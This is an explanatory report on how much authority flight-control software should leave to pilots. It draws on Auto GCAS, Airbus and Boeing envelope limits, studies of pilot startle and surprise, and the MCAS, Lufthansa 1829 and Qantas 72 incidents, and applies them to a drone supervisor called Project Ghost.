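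In one scenario, the pilot ended the experiment by overriding Guardrails and taking back control. While the software was on, it could resist every manoeuvre the pilot tried, but the pilot could still disengage it.

The team had already tried the method on small drones, with braking to a stop as the backup. One quadcopter stopped from more than 100 km/h without crossing a virtual fence.

### Automatic recovery from a dive

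The US Air Force has used a switching monitor, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), since 2014. It prevents a fighter from flying into the ground while its pilot is unconscious, disoriented or distracted. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such collisions caused 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's position with a stored terrain map and predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now. If that path comes within a safety buffer of the terrain, the system takes control. It rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, then returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

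The F-16 version always uses this one manoeuvre. Engineers can check a single manoeuvre thoroughly, and pilots readily accept this one because it matches their training.

Hobbs and colleagues list the collision avoidance system's requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. This order was critical in persuading pilots to accept the system.

"Do no harm" means that the recovery must not injure the pilot, damage the aircraft or make it uncontrollable. The system must not start a recovery during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. The pilot must also be able to interrupt a recovery or start one manually.

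Under "do not interfere", the system must stay inactive during landings, and the pilot must be able to turn it off. The pilot can also choose between normal buffers and a less protective minimum setting for low flying.

The hard part of designing an automatic recovery system is making it act late enough that an alert pilot who still has the situation under control won't regard it as a nuisance. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various speeds and angles and began to recover when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The researchers measured how many seconds each pilot had left before a recovery would have just scraped the ground. They chose 1.5 seconds as the design criterion, so an automatic recovery that begins with less time left than that does not count as a nuisance.

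*Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (Altunkaya and Özkol, 2025) states the same idea mathematically. A recovery is nuisance-free if at least one control reaches its permitted maximum and the aircraft's closest approach to the ground exactly equals the buffer. The paper's design kept a simulated F-16 from hitting the ground in 849 of 850 random dives, without predicting the flight path. The simulation did not test whether pilots would trust the design.

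Trust matters because pilots can turn Auto GCAS off. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots do so, and they would then lose its protection. The off switch therefore gives designers a strong reason to avoid false recoveries, and it also made pilots more willing to trust the system. Project Ghost's second rule would not allow such a switch, because it forbids the pilot to disarm a safety invariant.

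Auto GCAS can recover an aircraft when the pilot is unconscious and can't respond to a warning. It did so over Arizona in a rescue that Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* dates to 5 May 2016. An F-16 student passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g and more than 400 knots, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, radioed three times for the student to recover. During the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to Lockheed Martin, the student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled harder.

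JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports that on 2 December 2026 the head of Lockheed Martin Israel credited the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. That count may be years out of date, because a Lockheed Martin web page gives the same totals and parts of that page refer to 2019 and 2020 as the future. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives an undated count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft.

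Counting saves also requires judging what would have happened without the system, which is easy when the pilot was unconscious and harder in other cases. For the F-22, which has a different version of Auto GCAS, Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counts three saves, in 2016, 2020 and 2021, while Lockheed Martin counts only the one in 2020.

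More air forces are adopting Auto GCAS. Taiwan plans to fit it to all its F-16Vs before the end of 2028, according to Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026). Lawmakers there pressed for faster installation after an F-16V disappeared on a training flight in January 2026. The air force has said a computer failure may have caused that crash, so it is unclear whether the system would have prevented it.

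### Hard limits against soft limits

Airliners use automatic limits mainly to stop an alert pilot from stalling or overloading the aircraft. Airbus's hard limits work like the load limit in the Guardrails tests.

The Boeing 777's soft limits let a pilot pull 5 g if the pilot believes that is what it takes to miss a mountain (Aviation Today, 1999). A soft limit therefore cannot guarantee that the aircraft stays within its envelope, and the designer relies on the pilot to exceed the limit only for a good reason.

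The Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, compared the two designs in flight, and *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (Rogers, 1999) reports the results. Test pilots flew simulated escapes from terrain in an Airbus A330-200 and a Boeing 777-300, whose manufacturers recommend different techniques.

| | Airbus A330-200, hard limits | Boeing 777-300, soft limits |
|---|---|---|
| What the pilot does | Pulls the stick fully back and selects go-around thrust | Sets maximum thrust, levels the wings and raises the nose to 20 degrees |
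| Speed brakes, if extended | Retract automatically | The pilot retracts them |
| Avoiding a stall | The computers hold the wing at its best angle | The pilot watches a pitch limit on the display and eases off if the controls shake |
| Load limit of 2.5 g | The computers stop there | The controls get heavier, with no specific warning at 2.5 g |
| Going beyond the limits | Not possible | Possible with enough force |

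When the test pilots applied a set input without correcting it, neither the A330 nor the 777 had a distinct advantage. When they had to adjust their inputs to reach a target, they got more consistent results in the A330 and reached the target sooner. The 777 could pitch up faster and pull more g, which shortened the time it spent below its starting altitude but did not always reduce the height it lost.

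The tests also exposed a problem with training. Pilots benefit from a hard limit only if they trust it enough to pull all the way. Before the report, no US airline that flew these Airbus aircraft taught the full pull that Airbus recommended, because none thought it prudent. United Airlines changed its procedure because of the tests.

The evaluation team preferred soft limits despite the A330's results. Rogers calls this a subjective judgement, based on the possibility of an emergency the designers had not foreseen.

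The argument for letting pilots exceed a limit is strongest when the limit is lower than what the aircraft can survive. An airliner must withstand 2.5 g with a safety factor of 50%, which gives about 3.8 g before structural failure. At the bottom of a pull-out, an aircraft at speed *v* follows a curve of radius *v*²/*g*(*n* − 1), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *n* is the load factor. Raising *n* from 2.5 to 3.8 at the same speed shortens that radius by almost half. An aircraft held to 2.5 g could therefore hit the ground when a harder pull would have saved it. Rogers accepts that pulling more than 3.8 g may damage the aircraft, but adds that its structure "is more severely compromised by terrain impact".

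Rogers also calculated that a lightly loaded A320 might withstand 4.9 g, because its wing would be carrying less weight. Airbus's head of engineering told him that no engineering analysis supported that figure. A pilot who overrode a soft limit to pull 4.9 g would be relying on strength that had not been tested.

Designers have failed to foresee some emergencies. The F-16's original software had hard limits, and its designers had not predicted a type of deep stall that the aircraft later entered in flight. The limits prevented the control movement pilots needed to recover, so the pilots had to eject. The manufacturer later added a manual override. In 1993, an A320 landing in Warsaw skimmed over water on the runway. The software blocked reverse thrust until both main wheels carried weight, so the pilots lost braking time and ran out of runway. A hard limit can also act on false sensor data,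 and the pilot then has no direct way to override it.

The best argument for hard limits is that they let pilots act quickly. Few airline pilots have felt 2.5 g, and a pilot who is afraid of breaking the aircraft may pull too gently or too late. With a hard limit, the pilot can pull the stick fully back at once and get the most the software allows. The A330's more consistent escapes support this argument.

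Hard limits may also prevent the emergency. In 1985, the crew of a China Airlines 747 lost control after an engine failed, and the aircraft fell into a steep dive. They recovered by pulling an estimated 5.5 g, more than twice the design limit, and damaged the tail. Supporters of soft limits cite the case because a hard limit would have prevented that pull. Airbus replied that an A320 would never have entered the dive, because its protections would have kept it level after the engine failed.

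Supporters of hard limits and supporters of soft limits are weighing different risks. People can die under a hard limit when a pilot correctly judges that the aircraft must exceed it, and under a soft limit when a pilot exceeds it by mistake or hesitates for fear of doing so. The flight tests measured only how well pilots performed in one planned manoeuvre, so they could not show how often an unforeseen emergency would require exceeding the limit.

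Rogers recommended combining hard limits, which give pilots full performance with a simple pull, with a button that removes the limits in an emergency. The 777 already had a guarded switch that shut off its main flight computers and connected the pilot directly to the control surfaces. The Airbus aircraft had no equally convenient way to do this. An override button would keep the benefit of a quick pull, but pilots would need to recognise within seconds that the limit itself was the problem.

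The type of control also affects the choice between hard and soft limits. Unpublished research by Boeing and the aerospace company Calspan suggested that rising force does not work well as a warning on a control with little travel, such as Airbus's sidestick. Rogers thought Airbus might have had to use hard limits. Ordinary drone controllers have small sticks with plain springs, so the software cannot make them harder to move. A drone designer who wanted a soft limit would need to give the pilot another way to override it, such as a separate switch.

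Rogers objected most strongly to a proposal for automatic terrain recovery on a future Airbus with 600 to 800 seats. Ground proximity warnings had gone off falsely at high altitude, often because the radar altimeter had locked onto another aircraft in the same holding pattern. An automatic climb could then cause a collision, and Rogers called it unconscionable to build such a system without a pilot override. Auto GCAS, the automatic ground collision avoidance system later used on fighters, has a pilot override.

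## What stress does to the commands pilots give

A runtime monitor takes the pilot's commands as input, and their quality varies. Pilots usually give better commands when they expect a failure and have practised handling it than when they are unprepared for the same failure. How much authority to leave the pilot therefore depends partly on how people respond to unexpected failures.

Project Ghost added its list of vetoes because of three claims from a critical review of its own design: pilots under stress over-correct yaw (rotation about the vertical axis) when they see the drone drift, demand a return to launch when that is the worst option, and ignore visual warnings if the drone looks stable. Project Ghost cites no data for them. Most of the relevant experiments used airline pilots in simulators.

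### Startle, surprise and narrowed attention

Startle and surprise are different reactions. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, describe startle as a mainly physical reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening. Surprise is a mismatch between new information and what the person expected. A pilot who has been watching a storm approach can still be startled by a thunderclap. A slow, puzzling change on a display can surprise a pilot without being startling.

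The startle reflex comes within about a tenth of a second. The eyes blink, the elbows bend and the fingers curl (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026, *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*). A pilot holding a stick could presumably move it by reflex alone. If the threat persists, a general stress response follows. The heart beats faster and the pilot has less capacity for deliberate thought, so the resulting command may be late or hasty.

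Surprise affects the commands pilots give by disrupting their understanding of the situation. A surprised pilot has to discard one explanation of what the aircraft is doing and find another before choosing the right procedure. Until then, the pilot may competently carry out a procedure for the wrong problem.

Attentional tunnelling means focusing so narrowly on one display or task that one misses everything else, including alarms. Perseveration means continuing to pursue a goal after it has become unwise, often by repeating the same command. Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, link both to conflicts between people and automation. They also cite a report in which French accident investigators blamed attentional tunnelling for more than 40% of casualties in light-aircraft crashes.

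### Expected and unexpected stalls

Airline pilots practise emergencies regularly, but often in a form they can predict. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested whether that practice carries over to unexpected emergencies. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes the participants as 18 active Boeing 747 pilots. According to Landman and colleagues' summary, the pilots took longer to respond to unexpected events and had substantial difficulty applying procedures they had learned. Casner's team did not report checking how surprised the pilots were.

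Landman and colleagues designed an experiment to fill that gap. They gave 20 airline pilots, who averaged about 7,000 flying hours, a briefing on stall recovery and a practice session in a moving simulator. Each pilot then faced the same stall twice. A sudden tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds while the simulator trimmed the nose up without the pilot's knowledge.

In one run, the researchers told the pilot a stall was coming. In the other, they said the experiment had moved on to sensory illusions and, just as the stall began, asked the pilot to rate any motion sickness on a scale beside the throttles. Half the pilots flew the surprise run first.

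| Measure | Expected stall | Surprise stall |
|---|---|---|
| Disengaged the autothrottle first | 11 of 20 pilots | 6 of 20 |
| Began by lowering the nose | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lowered the nose enough and did not pull up too soon | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the trim to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Average time to first response | 2.0 s | 4.1 s |
| Average height lost | 1,508 ft | 1,693 ft |

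The pilots took the extra two seconds partly because they were distracted and looking away from their instruments. The change in the order of their actions is more informative. Pilots failed the nose-lowering test if they made a strong roll or rudder input at about the same time as they lowered the nose. One pushed fully forward while applying full aileron against a bank. Another lowered the nose correctly, then pulled up so early and so hard that the stall warning came back. These pilots knew broadly what to do but got the size, order or timing wrong.

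All 20 pilots still recovered safely. Many missed steps even when they expected the stall, so the practice had not made them fully proficient, and better-trained pilots might be less affected by surprise. The experiment is good evidence about surprise, but because the pilots did not report significantly more anxiety in the surprise run, it is weak evidence about fear, which could make performance worse in a real emergency.

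Surprise can also produce the wrong kind of command. In a study described in PsyPost's *Eye tracking study shows how unexpected aviation events can disrupt a pilot's cockpit scan*, some pilots reduced the throttle when they heard an unexpected stall warning, and some failed to lower the nose. Nobody made either mistake when they expected the stall. The researchers suggest the pilots who cut the throttle had noticed a problem but misdiagnosed it. Such a command can be prompt, smooth and moderate, so a monitor that checks only for violent stick movements would not flag it.

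Training affects these commands too. Landman (2023) compared pilots who had practiced by flying into stalls themselves with pilots who had started each exercise in a frozen emergency and had to recover at once. In a later surprise test, the first group pushed the nose down less aggressively. Oversized commands may therefore be partly a habit from training. Landman (2018) found that unpredictable, varied training helped pilots handle unexpected situations.

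### Startle near the ground

In June 2012, Martin, Murray and Bates had 18 pilots fly instrument approaches in an airline simulator. On such an approach, a pilot who cannot see the runway by a set decision altitude must climb away, which is called a go-around. The researchers set the cloud base 100 feet below the decision altitude, so a go-around was the correct choice. They startled the pilots 40 feet above the decision altitude, when delay mattered.

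*Startle, Freeze and Denial*, by Martin, Murray and Bates, reports how 18 pilots responded to the same startling stimulus. Five performed normally, six were slightly delayed, and the other seven either went around immediately on impulse or reacted very late. Three of those seven descended below 100 feet above the ground, and two of the three landed from severely unstable approaches. Because the stimulus made some pilots act too early and others too late, a designer cannot correct for startle just by allowing a few extra seconds.

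Martin and colleagues also cite research showing that a strong startle can impair thinking and dexterity for up to 30 seconds. That figure is an upper limit from experiments published between 1959 and 1983, some of which used brief noises or reproduced sonic bangs. If it held for drone pilots, the impairment could last well beyond the five seconds PX4 gives a pilot to reverse the kill switch.

Some pilots freeze under stress. Martin and colleagues describe a military student who froze during recovery from a spin and gripped the controls tightly until the instructor hit him. A frozen pilot may therefore still be sending a command steady enough to look deliberate. In interviews about 45 critical events, pilots described some denial of the problem in 15 of them, though it passed quickly. Inaction also appears in accident reports. Vector's *Startle!* (2017), an article from New Zealand's aviation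 authority, notes a nine-second delay before a pilot of AirAsia 8501 tried to take control.

The effect of startle looks less uniform in recent experiments. Chen and colleagues had 26 professional pilots fly eight scenarios in a simulated light twin-engine aircraft, including an engine failure, a lightning strike and two normal flights. While flying, the pilots listened to spoken digits and pressed a button once for odd numbers and twice for even ones. Slower answers meant that flying left them less spare mental capacity.

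Pilots answered 49 milliseconds more slowly for each extra point of startle on a five-point scale, so going from the lowest rating to the highest would add about a fifth of a second. Surprise had no significant effect once the analysis accounted for startle and for differences between scenarios and pilots. The engine failure slowed answers by 257 milliseconds compared with a normal take-off, beyond the effects of startle and surprise. Lightning startled the pilots most on average, but it required no action and they recovered quickly.

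Handling a failure therefore seems to use up more of a pilot's attention than the initial shock does. But the experiment measured the pilots' answers to a side task they knew was less important than flying, so it cannot show how much their control inputs deteriorated. Chen and colleagues also cite a 2025 laboratory study by Schwartz and colleagues that found no impairment after startle, and slight improvements when the task was mentally demanding.

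Experience appears to help. In Chen's experiment, pilots with more flying hours slowed down less. Flight Safety Foundation's *Managing the Unexpected* reports that in a study of 16 pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator, airline pilots took nearly twice as long as test pilots to react to unreliable airspeed readings. A single time allowance for all pilots would therefore work poorly, because the reaction times of qualified pilots can differ by nearly a factor of two.

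### A remote operator against an automatic return

Tessier and Dehais describe an experiment closer to a drone pilot's situation, although the vehicle was a ground robot. Thirteen people supervised the robot remotely as it searched for targets. When it found one, the operator took manual control to identify the target through the robot's camera. The experimenters then triggered a battery failure, which made the robot start driving back to base.

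The operator's screen showed the change in three places. The battery icon went from green to orange, the control-mode label blinked twice as it changed from "manual" to "supervised", and the words "Back to base" appeared in green. Nine of the 13 operators missed all three signals. Eye-tracking showed they had not looked at those parts of the screen. They kept steering towards the target while the robot kept trying to return to base.

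Tessier and Dehais explain the struggle in terms of authority. The operator and the robot could each take the steering from the other at any time, so neither could be sure of keeping it. Ranking one above the other would have settled who steered, but the operators still would not have known why the robot was resisting them.

In a second experiment with 11 people, the researchers replaced the camera picture for four seconds with a message about the battery and the return. Nine immediately let the robot go home. The other two said they understood the message but thought they had time to finish.

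The comparison is between two small groups, but the result makes sense. An extra alarm requires an operator to look away from the task, which a person with tunnelled attention fails to do. Removing the picture forces that shift of attention. This would be risky for a drone pilot steering by the camera, since four seconds without a view could cause a collision. A designer would need to have the drone enter a safe hover first.

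Tessier and Dehais also tried to detect tunnelling from the operator's gaze and heart rate. The alert level they calculated matched what observers saw in the two cases they present. A reliable detector would let software respond to the operator's condition, whereas Project Ghost applies the same vetoes to every pilot.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Designers of crewed aircraft build assumptions about pilots into their safety calculations. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined some of these assumptions after 346 people died in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019.

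The 737 MAX had a function called MCAS that moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack became too high. It relied on a single sensor at a time. On both flights, a sensor gave a false high reading, so MCAS pushed the nose down when it should not have. The pilots could reverse the movement with trim switches on the control wheel, but MCAS acted again five seconds later if the reading stayed high.

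Boeing had assessed what would happen if MCAS activated wrongly. As the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains, the company made four assumptions:

- Crews would readily recognise the movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure.
- Countering it would take no exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would act immediately to remove the extra force on the controls, for example by re-trimming.
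- Crews would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

FAA guidance allowed these assumptions, and Boeing used them to rate the hazard as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". That rating determined how strict the system's safety requirements were.

Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but it reproduced only the movement of the stabiliser and its direct effects. The tests left out the false sensor reading that could cause the movement, along with the other symptoms that reading would produce. On the real flights, the control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts indicated that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots had to work out which of several problems was most urgent, which the simulator tests had not required.

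The Lion Air crew countered more than 20 nose-down movements over about six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few. Each correction worked briefly before the problem returned. It is hard to tell from flight data alone whether such repetition is perseveration or a reasonable response by people who have not yet found the cause.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots' responses. Its seven recommendations to the FAA included assessing every alert that might accompany a failure, developing sound methods to test assumptions about pilots, and requiring systems that show crews the most urgent action. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said in a press release that the report did not analyse the pilots' actions.

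These findings apply to crewed airliners, but drone designers can use the same method. A test of whether pilots notice a lost position fix should include the low-battery alarm, the drifting picture and anything else the same fault would produce.

### Crews that cope

On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same faulty sensor reading. After several nose-down movements, the captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim. When he switched it back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he disconnected it again. The crew trimmed the aircraft by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

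Switching the trim back on exposed the aircraft to the fault again, but the result also pointed to the electric trim as the source of the trouble. The Ethiopian crew also appear to have disconnected the trim, and flight data suggest that the switches were no longer in the cutout position about 32 seconds before impact. MCAS then pushed the nose down for the last time. The other flight landed safely after its crew had switched the trim back on, but the Ethiopian aircraft was badly trimmed and its crew had far less time to recover.

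The figures quoted earlier from Neogi and colleagues show that more than one crew has prevented a catastrophe by improvising when there was no checklist for the malfunction. But those figures come from incidents that ended well, and accident reports come from flights that ended badly, so neither source gives the proportion of unforeseen failures that crews handle successfully.

Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, argue that crews will increasingly need to adapt when no procedure fits, because advanced aircraft can enter more states than checklists can cover. A list of vetoes has the same limit, because its designers can include only the dangerous combinations they have thought of.

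Still, eleven of Martin's 18 pilots performed normally or with only a slight delay, and all of Landman's recovered from the stall. A supervisor that overruled every startled pilot would also overrule many who were about to respond correctly.

### Project Ghost's claims about stressed pilots

Project Ghost says its vetoes block decisions that "statistically end flights badly", but gives no statistics. In the same record, it rejects training a model to predict dangerous pilot commands, partly because the necessary data do not exist. Its software tests cannot supply those data because they do not show how people behave.

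Cockpit studies are an imperfect substitute for studies of drone pilots. A drone pilot on the ground is usually in no personal danger, which may weaken the startle response, but cannot feel the aircraft move and depends more on a screen.

The claim that pilots ignore warnings has the best support. Nine of 13 remote operators missed three visual signs that their robot was going home because they were absorbed in identifying a target. "Ignore" may be the wrong word, since they never looked at the warnings. Project Ghost claims that pilots ignore warnings *if the vehicle appears stable*. That condition is plausible but untested by these studies, and the experiment with the remote operators did not vary how stable the robot looked. CHIRP (2025), a British confidential reporting programme, also suggested that drone software that counts people or cars in the camera picture could distract the pilot,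 but it offered no measurements.

The claim about yaw is plausible, but none of these experiments tests it. Landman's surprised pilots more often combined the recovery with strong roll or rudder inputs, but the published results do not separate roll from rudder. A crash report on ArduPilot's forum, *ArduPilot 4.6.3*, describes a drone pilot who responded to unwanted forward movement with full backward stick and three changes of flight mode before the drone hit a building. These commands were large and repeated, but the stick command was in pitch and was a reasonable way to try to stop. The cause of the crash was unknown.

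Project Ghost adds that over-correcting yaw saturates the inertial sensors, meaning the drone rotates faster than they can measure. Whether this happens depends on the hardware as well as the pilot. By default, the project counts a commanded rotation above 2.5 radians per second (about 143 degrees per second) as aggressive. A bench test could show whether that rate is near the sensors' limit. To test the claim about pilots, researchers could adapt Landman's design. They would give drone pilots the same drift in a simulator, once with a warning and once without, and compare their yaw commands.

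The return-to-launch claim has the weakest support. According to a study for EASA, the European aviation regulator, startled or surprised pilots may replace a well-learned procedure with the first thing that comes to mind, which for a drone pilot could well be the return button. Some of Martin's pilots similarly fell back on a standard escape when they went around on impulse. But the remote operators in the robot experiment resisted an automatic return.

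A calm pilot could also make a bad request to return if they cannot see how far the position estimate has drifted and what lies on the way home. Those two factors determine whether returning is worse than hovering or landing. Designers would need to compare pilots who have this information with pilots who do not before concluding that stress is the reason to refuse the command.

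## Commands that make the aircraft worse, and why they are allowed

Project Ghost obeys most commands that would make the aircraft's state worse, although a designer who expects stressed pilots to give bad commands has reason to refuse them. It dismisses a longer list of vetoes as "paternalism without evidence". Airbus gives its crews even more freedom, because they can use overhead pushbuttons to switch off the units that supply air data to the protections.

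### Why obey a command that looks harmful

Software checks a command against its own estimate of the aircraft's state, but the pilot may know something that the estimate lacks. A drone pilot standing nearby may see a cable that the camera has not detected, and the only way to avoid it may be a violent manoeuvre that ruins the position estimate.

The protection may also be wrong. If its sensors give false readings, it works as designed but responds to a situation that does not exist. A supervisor that uses the same sensors gets the same false readings, so it will rate switching off the protection as most dangerous when the pilot most needs to do it.

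A mode is "worse" if it has fewer functions, which is fair while all the functions work. But if one of them is pushing the nose towards the ground, a mode without that function is safer, and switching to that mode may be the only way to stop it.

Pilots can also catch sensor errors that the computers miss. Three sensors of the same type can fail together for the same reason, and if the computers go by majority, two wrong readings will outvote a correct one. A pilot can check the result against different evidence, such as the horizon, or the speed that a known combination of pitch and engine power should produce. If the software refuses to act on the pilot's conclusion, that check can't correct the error.

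However, most degrading commands are probably mistakes, because protections rarely fail, while pilots often err when surprised, as Landman's stall experiment showed. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody seems to have counted degrading commands in service.

Even so, it doesn't follow that software should refuse them. Let *p* be the probability that a degrading command is right, *R* the harm done by refusing a right one, and *C* the harm done by obeying a wrong one. Obeying is better on average when

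*p* × *R* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

If *R* is ten times *C*, obeying is better when the pilot is right more than one time in eleven. If *C* is ten times *R*, the pilot has to be right more than ten times in eleven. Designers cannot put reliable numbers into this formula, but they can often tell which of the two harms is larger.

### A fast rotation in low texture

Suppose a Project Ghost drone is flying down a corridor with plain white walls. The camera finds only 22 trackable points, so the drone is in low-texture mode and has slowed to 0.5 m/s. The pilot notices it drifting and pushes the stick hard to one side to turn it.

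Project Ghost first classifies the pilot's input as an aggressive manoeuvre if the pilot requests a rotation faster than 2.5 radians per second or holds the stick beyond 80% of its travel for more than 500 milliseconds. Anything milder counts as ordinary manual flight. Neither test depends on the pilot's reason for the input, so a deliberate dodge and a panicked over-correction get the same label.

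The supervisor then checks whether its veto list includes that label in combination with the current perception mode. Low texture combined with an aggressive manoeuvre is not on the list, so the drone executes the command and logs the event. The supervisor checks only the current combination and does not predict the result of the manoeuvre.

Turning at 2.5 radians per second could quickly make the drone lose visual tracking. At that rate, a camera with a 90-degree view (an illustrative figure) sees a completely new scene after about 0.6 seconds. The 22 points are out of view by then, and the software has to find replacements on blank walls in blurred images. After 0.2 seconds without a visual update, the software treats tracking as lost, and the drone hovers by dead reckoning for up to three seconds.

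Dead reckoning drifts fast. If the drone's estimate of which way is down is wrong by one degree, it counts about 0.17 m/s² of gravity as sideways acceleration. The position error is half the acceleration times the square of the time, or 0.8 m after three seconds. That is enough to reach a wall in a corridor two metres wide. By then the drone is also in a mode in which the supervisor would limit the command the drone has just carried out.

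The pilot may have been turning to look for texture, which is a sensible response. Project Ghost plans to have its own mission planner scan from side to side before the drone crosses a featureless area. Only the speed of the turn was a mistake, since a half-turn takes 1.3 seconds at 2.5 radians per second and about six seconds at a gentler 0.5.

The harm from refusing a fast rotation command depends on the axis. A multirotor moves sideways by tilting, and at 2.5 radians per second it reaches a 30-degree tilt in 0.2 seconds. Refusing that command could make the aircraft hit something the pilot was trying to avoid. Rotating a hovering drone about its vertical axis doesn't move it away from an obstacle, so slowing that rotation would add little risk. Project Ghost permits both under one label, but the permission is much easier to defend for the tilt than for the spin.

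### Frozen sensors on Lufthansa 1829

Airliners provide better evidence because investigators have reconstructed what crews did when a protection went wrong. Germany's accident investigation bureau described one such case in an interim report (BFU, 2015).

On 5 November 2014 a Lufthansa Airbus A321 took off from Bilbao in rain with 109 people on board. It had three angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes that turn with the airflow. About eight minutes after take-off, two of them froze, and their readings stayed near 4.5 degrees regardless of the wing's actual angle to the airflow.

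The stall protection's threshold angle falls as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound. At 67.5% of the speed of sound, the threshold had dropped to 4.2 degrees, slightly below the frozen reading. The protection did not activate yet, because the threshold is one degree higher while the autopilot is on. The co-pilot then saw odd speed markings on the display, disconnected the autopilot and briefly lowered the nose. With the autopilot off, the protection activated at once and pushed the nose down further.

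While this protection is active, the stick sets a target angle. Releasing the stick sets the target to the threshold, and holding it fully back sets the target to a maximum, which was then 5.8 degrees. The computers lower the nose until the measured angle matches the target. If the reading is frozen, the nose keeps dropping unless the pilot pulls back far enough to raise the target to the reading. As the aircraft speeds up in the descent, the threshold and the maximum both fall, so the pilot has to pull further. Once the maximum is below the frozen reading, even pulling fully back doesn't stop the nose from dropping.

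The Lufthansa crew did not reach that point. The co-pilot pulled the stick as far as three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. After about 45 seconds the commander took over, pulled the stick fully back and levelled off at 27,000 feet, about 4,000 feet lower than before. He had to keep the stick more than halfway back to stay level.

That lasted about 54 minutes. The crew used pitch and power tables to confirm the airspeed, but found no checklist that fit the situation. They reset two computers, one after the other, but this had no effect. They also exchanged text messages with the airline's technicians, who had automatically received the readings of all three sensors.

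An onboard fault message listed the third sensor, the only one still working. The flight-control computers had rejected its data because they differed from the data from the two frozen sensors. The technicians suggested switching off the third air data unit if necessary. The crew switched it off, saw no change, and switched it back on.

The technicians then concluded that the first two sensors might be frozen. They advised switching off the air data units connected to them, warned that this would put the aircraft into alternate law, and added that switching off the second unit might be enough. The crew switched off the second unit. The computers had already rejected the third, so they changed to alternate law, which turned off the stall protection. The commander no longer had to pull, the autopilot worked again, and the crew landed safely 50 minutes later.

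This flight illustrates most of the case for obeying the crew. The protection and most of the sensors were wrong, and the way out was a mode with fewer protections. A supervisor working from the frozen readings would have calculated that the aircraft was close to a stall and that the crew was about to remove its stall protection, so refusing the command would have seemed fully justified.

### A procedure that regulators ordered and then withdrew

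EASA (2014) issued an emergency directive on 9 December 2014 that turned crews' permission to degrade the aircraft into an instruction for the whole A320 family, including the A321. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* (2015) reproduces the procedure and applies it to 953 aircraft on the US register. If the nose keeps going down at a safe speed and pulling back does not stop it, the crew must immediately follow this instruction: "Keep on one ADR. Turn off two ADRs." An ADR, or air data reference, is the part of each unit that processes air data.

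Crews can switch off any two units without finding out which sensor is wrong, because losing two puts the aircraft into alternate law. The Lufthansa crew and their technicians spent most of an hour trying to identify the fault. The procedure also lists warning signs on the speed display, so that crews can act before a dive starts. However, with two units off, the display may show the wrong speed for the stall warning.

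To address the fault itself, regulators later required airlines to replace the vulnerable sensors, and the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2019) required new software in the computers that control the elevators and ailerons. According to FAA documents, an earlier version of that software improved monitoring of the angle of attack.

EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2015-0135R3* (2018) allowed airlines to remove the procedure from the manual once an aircraft had suitable sensors and software. *Airworthiness Directive 2019-0309* (2019) made the removal mandatory. EASA still considered the procedure beneficial on unmodified aircraft, but feared that crews of modified aircraft might apply it wrongly, which would add to their workload and reduce their control of the aircraft.

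Whether using the switches was a remedy or a hazard therefore depended on which A320 the crew was flying. In terms of the formula, the modifications meant the command was needed much less often, so a larger share of its remaining uses were mistakes. EASA responded by changing the manual and left the switches in place.

### False data on Qantas 72

A crew can have the switch needed to deal with a fault but no reason to press it. *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, describes an Airbus A330 that was cruising at 37,000 feet on 7 October 2008 when one of its three air data units began sending brief false values, or spikes, to other systems.

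The flight-control computers had a check to prevent this. They normally averaged the angle of attack from the first two units, and if either value jumped, they used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. The check could miss spikes 1.2 seconds apart. It missed them on this flight, and the computers pitched the nose down sharply.

The captain pulled back on the stick immediately, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. The dive threw people against the ceiling and injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes later, and the aircraft again took about two seconds to respond to the stick.

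Warnings began two minutes before the first dive but were little help. Stall and overspeed alarms kept sounding, although the aircraft was neither too slow nor too fast. The fault message concerned the faulty unit's inertial half, but no message reported that its air data half was sending false angles. None of the messages pointed to a problem with the flight controls.

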